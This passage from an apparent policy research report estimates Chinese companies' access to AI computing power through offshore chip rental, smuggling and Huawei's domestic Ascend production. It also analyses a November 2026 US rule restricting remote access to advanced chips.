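|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Oracle | Johor, Malaysia | Not public | Not public | In use |
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud | Malaysia | 36,000 B200 | 90,000 | Planned, March 2026 |
| Various companies | Megaspeed | Southeast Asia | about 86,000, mixed | about 190,000 | Found on site, 2025 |
| INF Tech | Indosat | Jakarta, Indonesia | about 2,300 GB200 | 5,800 | Reported contract, 2025 |

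Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that rents out chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies. Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch AI, reported that Nvidia had found the equivalent of about 86,000 of its GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. The table assumes that 80% of them are B200s and the rest are H100-class chips, the mix implied by Epoch AI's figures for other chips that Megaspeed imported. INF Tech is a much smaller Shanghai AI company. The offshore market also extends to Japan, where Tencent is reportedly the main user of Datasection's Blackwell chips.

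SemiAnalysis projects nearly 4 gigawatts of overseas leases by 2029. At the power use Humain expects for its new Nvidia chips, 4 gigawatts could support about 3.2 million H100e, three times ChinaTalk's estimate for all remote access in 2025. But some of the leased space will hold ordinary servers, and the November rule may leave some of it without the chips its tenants wanted.

### Estimating how much Chinese companies rent

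ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria used press reports and tender documents to estimate a range of possible sizes for each known offshore project. The range is narrow for INF Tech, whose chip count is known, and wide for ByteDance's cluster in Johor. He added ranges for chips rented in American, European and other Asian data centres, then multiplied the total by an uncertain factor to allow for unreported arrangements. Thousands of random draws from these ranges gave a median of 1,026,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

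Much of ChinaTalk's estimate comes from chips that outsiders can't identify. The Megaspeed and INF Tech chips in the table come to about 195,000 H100e, a fifth of ChinaTalk's median. Adding all of Aolani's planned chips would raise that to only 285,000, less than half of the lower end of the interval. Oracle's cluster and unreported contracts would have to provide most of the rest. Zakaria asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves companies based in China, and none told him.

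Data-centre power capacity provides a rough check on the estimate. One million H100e would need about 1.3 gigawatts if all the chips were recent Blackwells, or 1.5 gigawatts if they were H100s. That is about a tenth of the 15 gigawatts of data-centre capacity that SemiAnalysis counts in Asia outside China. The estimate is therefore physically possible, especially since some of the rented chips are in Europe and the United States, but a total of half a million would be possible too.

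Unlike a count of owned chips, the remote-access total can also change within weeks, because a cloud company can give a Chinese customer's servers to someone else when the contract ends. Chinese companies were using the 1.03 million H100e but have no right to keep them.

### Whether distance prevents training

Zakaria argues that latency, the delay in sending data over a network, probably prevents Chinese companies from using their offshore chips for large training runs. If he were right, most of the 1.03 million H100e would be useful only for inference and small experiments.

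Training is very sensitive to delays between chips, which must exchange results many times a minute, but the distance between the cluster and its engineers hardly matters. A signal takes roughly 0.02 seconds to travel through optical fibre from Beijing to Johor, about 4,500 kilometres away. An engineer who starts a two-month training run and checks its progress would not notice that delay.

Moving the training data is not a serious obstacle either. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which would take up 60 terabytes at about four bytes each. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer that in about 13 hours. Video takes far more space, but a company has to move it only once.

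The reporting also contradicts Zakaria. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the Chinese companies training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centres. Moonshot asked European providers about training clusters a year later. BIS evidently believes offshore training works, since it wrote the November rule largely to prevent it.

Latency would be a problem if a company tried to combine chips in Johor and Inner Mongolia in one training run. The 1.03 million H100e are also spread over many sites, so the size of the largest possible run depends on the largest single cluster. A reader commenting under the ChinaTalk article suggests that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are another limit. These restrictions could keep some training in China, particularly for models that learn from customers' conversations, but they would not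 stop a company from training on public text abroad.

### The US rule of November 2026

The House of Representatives had already passed a bill to restrict remote access to chips, and *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) reported in August that new limits could mean more compliance work for operators in Southeast Asia. On 16 November BIS released an interim final rule, which took effect on publication on 19 November. BIS can still change the rule after public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

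The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), although the Commerce Department normally handles export controls. The previous week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported.

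The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to Chinese companies. The same applies if the computing power is for companies based in Macau or in other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. The bureau will decide applications case by case.

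"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, the rating that BIS uses for individual chips. Dividing by a chip's own rating gives the number that a data centre can provide without a licence:

- H100: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 757 chips
- B200: 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 chips

This is small for a modern training run. DeepSeek trained V3 in 57 days, but the same run would have taken 153 days on 757 chips. INF Tech's reported cluster in Jakarta is almost eight times the limit.

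A company can't get around the limit by dividing a large cluster among several buildings, because BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. To reach ChinaTalk's 1.03 million H100e without licences, Chinese companies would need more than 1,300 unlinked data centres, each just below the limit.

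### Whom the rule binds

The licence requirement applies to the companies that supply or control the chips. Nvidia or a server maker must apply before it exports chips to a data centre that it knows will serve large Chinese customers. The data centre's owner or operator must apply if it starts serving such customers after the chips have arrived. The Chinese customer doesn't apply, but it can't lawfully receive the service without a licence.

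Chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including whether they have direct or indirect Chinese owners. Data centres that serve companies from the affected countries must also identify the end users, according to ABC News. These checks would give the US government some of the information that Zakaria could not get from cloud companies. They would be less useful when a customer hides its owners well, because a supplier's duty depends on what it knows or should have known.

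The rule separately requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting conditions, but the exemption does not cover serving Chinese customers. Oracle can therefore bring chips into Johor for its other customers without a country licence, but it would still need permission to use them for a large ByteDance contract.

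ByteDance may benefit from another exemption, for "commercial recommender systems" such as those that choose posts on social media. TikTok's overseas servers can keep selecting videos, which takes a lot of computing power. But the same GPUs can also train a language model, and an operator may struggle to tell which a customer is using them for.

The new requirement appears not to cover chips inside the United States, because it applies to exports and later transfers abroad. BIS's published reasons for it refer throughout to data centres overseas. If so, Chinese companies could still rent chips in American data centres located in the United States.

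### What happens to existing contracts

Under the rule, data centres that were already providing more than the permitted amount must get a licence within 90 days of the effective date, by 17 February 2027. The rule does not cancel contracts or order anyone to switch off chips, but operators that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions". Losing access to new Nvidia chips would be a severe penalty for a cloud company that needs them every year, but would matter much less to a company with one finished cluster and no plans to expand. Shipments already on their way have a separate 30-day allowance, with conditions.

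The rule also contains claims about whether earlier data-centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access were legal. Morrison Foerster calls these claims significant "but contestable". BIS may therefore treat some of these projects as violations, despite its opinions of 2009 and 2014. An operator whose local partner was a front for a Chinese buyer would have the weakest defence, because selling chips to Chinese-owned companies abroad already required a licence.

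The 1.03 million H100e that ChinaTalk counts won't necessarily become unavailable in February 2027, because some of the chips may serve recommender systems and BIS may license other uses. But projects that have not yet received their chips, including most of the 4 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis counts, now need Washington's approval almost everywhere outside the United States.

### How China and the host countries responded

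China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Chinese companies responded mainly by changing their plans. Moonshot dropped its Indonesian deal, and Tencent and Alibaba warned that tighter access to computing power could affect their own plans.

The host countries have a strong reason to cooperate with Washington, because BIS threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. Singapore agreed to continue talks with the United States about Megaspeed, and Malaysia opened its own investigation into a Megaspeed subsidiary. Both governments were already under pressure over the physical movement of chips, so the new rule is not the only reason for these steps.

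Nvidia loses some potential customers, but its sales should fall little while American companies want more chips than it can make. Southeast Asian landlords have more to lose, because a building designed around one Chinese tenant may be hard to fill. American cloud companies could take some of that space, since the country licence requirement does not apply to them.

### The allegations behind the smuggling estimate

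Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI made two estimates. It based the first on chips that had allegedly left legitimate supply chains outside China, and the second on the number of sellers in China and how much they sold. If both estimates were perfect, they would match, because every smuggled chip leaves one market and enters the other.

For the first estimate, Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and news investigations in 2024 and 2025. The allegations cover about 157,000 chips, equal to 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nine-tenths of that computing power.

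| Case | Chips | H100e | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | about 80,000 | 141,000 | US indictment |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | Difference between imports and chips found |
| Ten smaller cases | about 27,000 | 30,000 | Indictments and news reports |
| Total | about 157,000 | 282,000 | |

The largest case concerns Supermicro, an American server maker. US prosecutors allege that several of its employees directed $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to an intermediary, which sent most of them on to China, including $510 million worth in April and May 2025. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

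The evidence on Megaspeed is less direct. Bloomberg reported that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia found about 86,000 at its sites, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. Some or all of them may have gone to China, but they could also be in storage, at a site Nvidia did not inspect, or with another owner outside China.

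The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US and Singaporean officials inspected the company. The US Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation.

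Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role. They are still investigating the company and six other people. Singapore prosecutors have charged another executive over purchases of 917 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. At eight GPUs per server, that would be about 7,300 chips, or 15% of the number missing. Megaspeed describes its business as lawful and has announced an audit of its restricted GPUs. It also told reporters that it was investigating its export practices, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026).

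The missing Megaspeed chips belong in ChinaTalk's smuggling category if they are in China, and in its remote access category if they are still in Southeast Asia and serve Chinese customers. Finding them might therefore change the split between the two categories without greatly changing the amount of computing power Chinese companies can use.

### Why the detection rate matters so much

The allegations are too high in one respect, because some may be false and some of the diverted chips may never have reached China. They are too low in another, because authorities and journalists miss many cases. Epoch AI corrects for both:

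Smuggled computing power = alleged diversions × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of the Supermicro servers reached China. The midpoint of that range is about 106,000 H100e. If half of Megaspeed's missing chips also got there, they add 56,000, and the smaller cases bring the total to about 191,000. Epoch AI counts about 80% of that total, or 153,000 H100e, to allow for inaccurate reporting.

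Everything after that depends on how much smuggling has come to light:

| Share detected | Estimated total, H100e |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

This simplified calculation comes close to Epoch AI's result for diversions, a median of 530,000 H100e with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Almost all of the interval's width comes from uncertainty about the detection rate. Epoch AI gives that rate as 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a note. Using 60% as the upper limit would raise the lowest result by about a third.

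Epoch AI drew its median of 25% from detection rates for tax evasion, at about 25%, and corporate fraud, at 33%, rather than from data about chips. It argues that investigators should find a larger share of chip smuggling than of other illicit trade, because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments. This argument is reasonable and consistent with the Supermicro case, but it is too imprecise to show whether the detection rate is 15% or 40%.

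The estimate also depends on assumptions about individual cases. If only the $510 million specified in the Supermicro indictment reached China, the estimate at a 25% detection rate would fall from 610,000 to about 370,000 H100e. If none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China, it would fall to about 430,000.

### Counting the sellers inside China

Epoch AI's second estimate multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters could find sellers because the sellers advertise to customers, and selling restricted chips is not illegal within China. In 2024 The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and contacted 25 directly, while The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11.

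The number of sellers is better known than how much each one sells. Epoch AI assumes that there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024 and that a typical seller sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. For example, 75 sellers averaging 2,000 chips each would sell 150,000. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, so the total would be about 183,000. If sellers averaged 1,000 chips each, the total would be half that.

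The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of smuggled Nvidia chips were sold between April and July 2025, after the US stopped H20 sales. One seller reportedly accounted for nearly $400 million of this, so a few large sellers can matter more than dozens of small ones. Epoch AI estimates that $1 billion corresponds to about 24,000 chips, equivalent to 44,000 H100s, assuming just over half were B200s.

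This method gives a median of 700,000 H100e for the whole period through 2025, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combined this estimate with the diversion estimate by drawing a random value from each and taking a weighted average. Its published result has a median of 660,000 and an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI gives more weight to the diversion estimate, so a weighted average of the two medians would be below 615,000. The combined median is at least 45,000 higher than that average because Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two ranges instead. Each range has a long upper tail, so this method pushes the median up, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

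Averaging the two estimates also narrows the interval, which would be fully justified only if their errors were independent. But the estimates share some evidence. Five of the ten smaller smuggling cases appear in both lists, and some of the servers the Financial Times found on sale may be the same ones prosecutors describe in the Supermicro case. The interval should probably be somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

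### How the three smuggling estimates compare

The think tank CNAS made the first detailed estimate, which covered only 2024. ChinaTalk started from that estimate and added 2025. The table gives each median as Epoch AI presents it, with the 90% interval in brackets.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | Based on CNAS | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
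| Chips, 2025 | None | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | Based on CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | None | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| H100e, total | None | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's figure for 2025 is 168,000 H100e higher than ChinaTalk's. Slightly more than half of the difference comes from a higher chip count, and the rest from a larger share of Blackwells. Epoch AI has good reasons to assume a larger share, since the Financial Times found that the B200 was the most widely available smuggled chip, and most of Megaspeed's missing chips also seem to be Blackwells.

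The estimates are similar, but this only weakly supports any of them because they are not independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI used CNAS's ranges for the number of Chinese sellers and their sales. The Supermicro indictment also influenced both later estimates. Before the indictment, ChinaTalk's model gave a median of 240,000 H100e for 2025. Afterwards, Zakaria raised the lower bound of smuggling, and the median rose by 30% to 312,000.

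Trade records are a more independent check. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.2 billion more in server imports from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded in exports to China. At the Supermicro case's ratio of dollars to computing power, that difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. Some of those servers may have been legal, and other chips could have arrived through other countries. The difference is therefore evidence of large-scale smuggling, but it doesn't show whether the total was 300,000 or a million.

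Smuggling may have stopped growing in 2026. Epoch AI expected it to fall after several major operations were disrupted, and the United States had begun to license H200 exports to China. But Beijing kept most of those H200s out of the mainland, where prices rose to several times what Nvidia charged. As long as that difference lasts, smugglers can make large profits, and the new limits on renting abroad may bring them more customers.

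### Which companies each route favours

Offshore rental has favoured large internet companies. A supplier that spends billions of dollars on a cluster wants a tenant that can pay for several years, as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent can. These companies can also use the same sites to run inference for their foreign customers. Smaller developers can rent offshore too, as INF Tech did, but a company like Moonshot has less to offer a supplier than ByteDance does.

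Smuggled chips have been more useful to buyers who need hundreds or a few thousand GPUs and can't get licences or foreign contracts. One seller told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. A Chinese electrical appliance company reportedly ordered 2,400 for $120 million, or $50,000 each. Epoch AI found that smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Nvidia also won't service them, which makes large training clusters harder to keep running.

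The largest companies have more to lose by buying smuggled chips, because they depend on US licences and foreign suppliers for many of their other chips. They may still have bought some. The Supermicro allegations involve far more hardware than small buyers would normally need, and the final users of most of it are not publicly known. The White House has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on banned chips, which suggests that leading developers may be among the users.

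The November rule reduces the big companies' advantage. A start-up that rents 500 H100s in Singapore can keep them without a licence if the data centre's total for Chinese customers stays below the limit. ByteDance's plans in Malaysia are more than 100 times that limit, so it must get a licence from BIS or find the computing power elsewhere.

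## What Chinese-made chips add

Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI's study of the company's production and plans. Together, these chips will have the computing power of 880,000 H100e. That is about half of what ChinaTalk counted in mainland China at the end of 2025, but less than 4% of the 23 million H100e that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main limit on Huawei's output, because China makes little of it and is running out of its foreign stockpile. Several Chinese companies have trained very large models on domestic chips. In the best-documented case, the chips did about half as much useful work as their H100e value implies.

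### Logic dies from SMIC

SMIC makes most of the logic dies for new Ascends. US export controls keep the most advanced chip-printing machines out of China, so SMIC uses older ones and prints the finest layers in several passes, which is slow and expensive. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips.

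Large dies are more likely than small ones to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, a defect density that leaves 70% of 137 mm² phone processor dies working would leave only 12% of 800 mm² dies working. The table applies that defect density to Huawei's two latest designs.

| Per 300 mm wafer | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each logic die | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Dies that fit | about 80 | about 143 |
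| Share that work | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies | 14 | 50 |
| Chips, at two dies each | 7 | 25 |
| H100e | 5.4 | 12.5 |

*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives SMIC's reported yield as below 50%, compared with 90% for TSMC. SMIC's defect rate isn't public, and chipmakers can rescue some faulty dies by switching off the damaged parts. The low yield explains why Huawei made its newest chip weaker than the previous one, as smaller dies give it more than twice as much computing power from each wafer.

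SMIC could probably make logic dies for far more Ascend chips than Huawei can finish. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (SemiAnalysis, 2025), Patel, Kourabi and colleagues expected SMIC to be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. At the yields in the table, a third of that capacity would supply logic dies for 1.7 million 910Cs or 6 million 950s a year. Huawei is also building its own chip factories.

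### The dies that TSMC made

Until recently Huawei depended much less on SMIC, because it obtained about 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC through intermediaries, in violation of US export controls. Epoch AI names one of the intermediaries, Sophgo, and puts the purchases at roughly $500 million. SemiAnalysis calculated that the dies were enough for 800,000 910Bs, which use one die each, and 1.05 million 910Cs, which use two.

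Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Those chips contain roughly 2 million dies, so Huawei could have built all of them from TSMC's dies, even if it lost a fifth in packaging. SMIC made some of the dies, so Huawei probably entered 2026 with TSMC dies left over. Patel and colleagues expected that stock to run out by about mid-2026.

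These chips are Chinese designs, but much of their silicon is foreign. A teardown of the 910C showed logic dies from TSMC and HBM from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei's sales in 2024 and 2025 are therefore poor evidence of what China can make by itself.

### Memory

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM before US controls took full effect at the end of December 2024. Samsung alone shipped 7 million in the month between the announcement of the controls and the compliance deadline, according to Patel and colleagues.

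Epoch AI estimates how much of this stock Huawei had left at the start of 2026:

- Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.
- It had used them in about 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight each. That is 6.1 million stacks, or 7.6 million if a fifth of the chips failed in packaging.
- The remaining 2.8 million stacks would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, after the same packaging losses.

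Epoch AI adds another 150,000 910Cs because it thinks Huawei also used smuggled HBM in 2025, which would have saved some of the stockpile.

China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is starting to produce HBM, but probably too slowly to replace the stockpile. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume. Huawei was selling chips with Huawei-branded HBM without naming the manufacturer. In early December, Huawei asked prospective customers for its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, to supply their own HBM, according to *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026). This is strong evidence that memory is the main constraint, since Huawei would be unlikely to give its customers such a difficult task if it had enough HBM.

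Huawei has two ways to reduce its need for standard HBM. The first is already in production in the 950PR, which uses memory that probably resembles the kind in phones and laptops. CXMT can make that kind in large quantities. The 950PR reads its memory at half the rate of the 910C, so Huawei sells it for processing users' requests, a stage of inference that depends more on arithmetic than on memory speed.

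The second is a custom form of HBM that Huawei's researchers will describe at a conference in February 2027. Its connection to the logic die is 4,096 bits wide, twice the width of HBM4, the newest standard. Twice as many wires can carry the same data at half the speed per wire, so slower Chinese memory dies might be good enough. But a conference paper does not show that anyone can mass-produce this memory.

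### Packaging and networking

Packaging joins the logic dies and memory on a shared base. Epoch AI assumes that 20% of Ascend chips fail at this stage, and each failure wastes good dies and scarce HBM. Packaging will become harder because Huawei plans to quadruple the performance of its chips between the 950 and the 970, which is due in late 2028. SMIC's next process should fit only 20% more transistors into the same area, so the remaining 3.3-fold increase has to come mostly from putting more silicon in each package. If all of it came from added silicon, each package would need about 2,700 mm² of logic dies instead of 800 mm².

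Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its new SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, links up to 8,192 Ascend 950s, or about 4,100 H100e. One of Nvidia's 72-GPU Blackwell racks has only 180 H100e, but all its GPUs can exchange data at full speed at the same time, as can the 384 chips in Huawei's older CloudMatrix. The SuperPoD groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system. Its chips can't all exchange data at full speed at once because data travelling between distant chips has to share the links between these groups.

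Huawei promises 2 TB/s of bandwidth for each Ascend 950, counting both directions, so a chip can send 1 TB/s into the network. How much of that reaches a chip in another pod depends on the traffic, and Huawei doesn't publish the figures needed to calculate it, such as how much data can pass between two halves of the system. A developer can avoid some congestion by placing the parts of a model that communicate most on neighbouring chips, but that takes good software, and Huawei's software is weaker than its hardware.

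### How Epoch AI counts Huawei's output

Epoch AI estimated how many chips each source of memory could support in 2026. The H100e figures below count each 950 as 0.5 H100e and each 910C as 0.77, and they add up to slightly less than Epoch AI's own median of 880,000.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Chinese memory other than HBM | 750,000 | 375,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM from earlier years | 430,000 | 331,000 |
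| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 866,000 |

The number of chips nearly doubles from 800,000 in 2025, but their computing power grows by only about two-thirds, because the 950 is weaker than the 910C. DeepSeek's planned 160,000 950DTs would take half of what Huawei can make in 2026, which fits reports that DeepSeek may wait more than a year for them.

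The figure of 750,000 950PRs comes from a press report about Huawei's plans. The weakest input is the estimate of smuggled HBM. Epoch AI assumed that unusual revenue increases at two Samsung distributors came from smuggling, then divided them by a price of $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative.

For Chinese HBM, Epoch AI starts from SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT will raise production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. It assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. The timing assumptions cut the estimated number of chips with Chinese HBM by three quarters. Without them, Huawei could make 960,000 950DTs from Chinese HBM, and its total output would be about 1.24 million H100e, still only 5% of Nvidia's. If Downing is right and CXMT has contributed almost nothing,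 the total would be about 760,000 H100e, or 3% of Nvidia's. The comparison with Nvidia therefore hardly depends on the most uncertain assumptions. At the extremes of Epoch AI's own intervals, Huawei's output reaches 6% of Nvidia's.

### Where the forecasts differ

SemiAnalysis has published both a much higher and a much lower figure for 2026 than Epoch AI.

| Forecast for 2026 | Ascend chips | Main assumption |
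|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, high | More than 5 million | Enough HBM for every logic die |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | All sources of memory |
| Patel and colleagues, low | 250,000–300,000 | Chinese HBM only |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 240,000 | No stockpile, smuggling or other memory |

Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis agree closely about Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), partly because Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's data. SemiAnalysis is much more optimistic about logic dies, but it doesn't expect Huawei to get enough HBM for 5 million chips. If Huawei did, the chips would provide about 3.9 million H100 equivalents (H100e), or 17% of Nvidia's output.

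Most of the difference between the low forecast and Epoch AI's 1.5 million comes from the 950PR. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that slower memory was unsuitable for leading models and large-scale inference, so they left out chips that use it. Huawei has since designed the 950PR around such memory and reportedly plans to ship 750,000 of them. These chips can process long documents well but generate answers slowly, so whether they should count in full depends on what they are used for.

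The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, which matches Epoch AI's total. The brokerage Citic Securities expects Chinese chips to meet the needs of more large models in 2027, but that could happen without much growth in China's share of the world's computing power.

### The gap through 2030

Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The Ascend 950 has half the 8-bit performance of the H100, which came out four years earlier. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, is the first Ascend expected to come close to the B200, which was released in late 2024.

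How far Huawei's chips lag Nvidia's depends on what is measured. Nvidia's B300 has almost seven times the peak 4-bit performance of Huawei's 950, but only twice the memory bandwidth of the 950DT. If a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the two chips provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar. The Huawei chip may therefore be much more competitive for generating text than its H100e value suggests.

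In September, Huawei brought forward the launch of the training version of its Ascend 960 chip by three quarters but admitted that it could not meet demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). An earlier launch adds little computing capacity if the chips lack memory.

Over time, Epoch AI expects memory to matter less and chip performance to matter more. It compares Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make from Chinese HBM alone:

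Nvidia's advantage = ratio of usable HBM × ratio of computing power per gigabyte of HBM

In 2026, Nvidia's production in H100e is about 200 times (73 × 2.7) what Huawei can make from Chinese HBM. By 2028 the ratio falls to about 100 (11 × 9). The first factor shrinks because Chinese memory makers expand, and the second grows because Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's. Huawei would then make about 1 million H100e a year from Chinese HBM, against nearly 100 million for Nvidia. Even in an optimistic scenario with 18 times as much Chinese HBM production in 2030 as at the end of 2026, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei would make only 12 to 18 million H100e.

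In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack logic dies on top of each other, a method it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone processors and expects to use the method in an Ascend chip in 2030. A two-layer stack works only if both dies work, which is a severe problem for large dies because they are more likely to have defects. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, half of all two-layer stacks of phone dies would work, but only about 1% of those made from 800 mm² dies would. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack its logic dies in 2028, using a much denser process.

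### The other Chinese makers

Huawei shipped about half of the AI chips that Chinese companies sold in 2025. The figures below come from the market research firm IDC, as reported by Reuters. The Hygon and Iluvatar CoreX figures are rough because they are based on rounded market shares.

| Maker | Chips shipped in 2025 | Known or reported users |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 812,000 | Huawei's cloud, DeepSeek, Z.ai and many others |
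| T-Head | 265,000 | Alibaba, its cloud customers, China Unicom |
| Kunlunxin | 116,000 | Baidu and outside customers |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | ByteDance and others |
| Hygon | about 80,000 | Buyers of servers from Sugon, a major shareholder |
| Iluvatar CoreX | about 50,000 | ByteDance (reported order) |
| Others, including MetaX | about 210,000 | Various |
| Total | about 1.65 million | |

Most of these chips are weak. The makers other than Huawei shipped about 840,000 in 2025 alone, but ChinaTalk credits nine of them with only 200,000 H100e for all years through 2025. If both counts are about right, the average chip provides less than a quarter of an H100e.

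More chip designers do not necessarily mean more computing power for China, because they compete for the same advanced wafers and HBM. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as its rivals expand. Companies that design their own chips, such as Alibaba and Baidu, can decide who gets them.

ByteDance has no such chip in large-scale use yet, so it buys from several makers. It reportedly planned to order at least 50,000 inference chips from Iluvatar CoreX (Chen, 2026, *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker*), about as many as Iluvatar sold to all its customers in 2025. At a quarter of an H100e each, 50,000 chips would add about 12,500 H100e, a small increase in ByteDance's stock.

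Government pressure also affects who buys Chinese chips. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told state-funded data centres to stop using foreign AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any already installed. Private companies have more freedom, although officials have told the largest ones to use Chinese chips for inference where possible.

This pressure is hard to separate from companies' own preferences. Buyers on the mainland pay several times Nvidia's price for an H200, so many still want Nvidia's chips. Pressure can also come from US rules, which treat the use of Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world as a possible violation. Blablová and Rahman argue that this makes the chips risky for Chinese companies to adopt. But a company that can't get enough Nvidia chips has a reason to buy Chinese ones even without instructions from Beijing.

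### From inference to training

Chinese developers have mostly used domestic chips for inference and kept their Nvidia chips for training. Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers had trained more than 90% of them on Western hardware. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

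Training is harder because a single failure can stop a run on thousands of chips, and because Huawei's software is less mature, so developers often have to rewrite and test many basic operations themselves. Several companies have now done this for very large models.

*Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes one early example, in which China Telecom and Huawei trained a family of models entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. The largest has more than a trillion weights. The models are mixtures of experts, which contain many smaller networks and use only a few of them for each token.

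### Meituan's 50,000 chips

The best-documented large training run is by Meituan, a food-delivery company. In June 2026 it released LongCat-2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses about 48 billion of them for each token. Shen (2026), in *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips*, reported Meituan's claim that this was China's first trillion-parameter model trained entirely on domestic hardware, although China Telecom's largest model appears to have come earlier.

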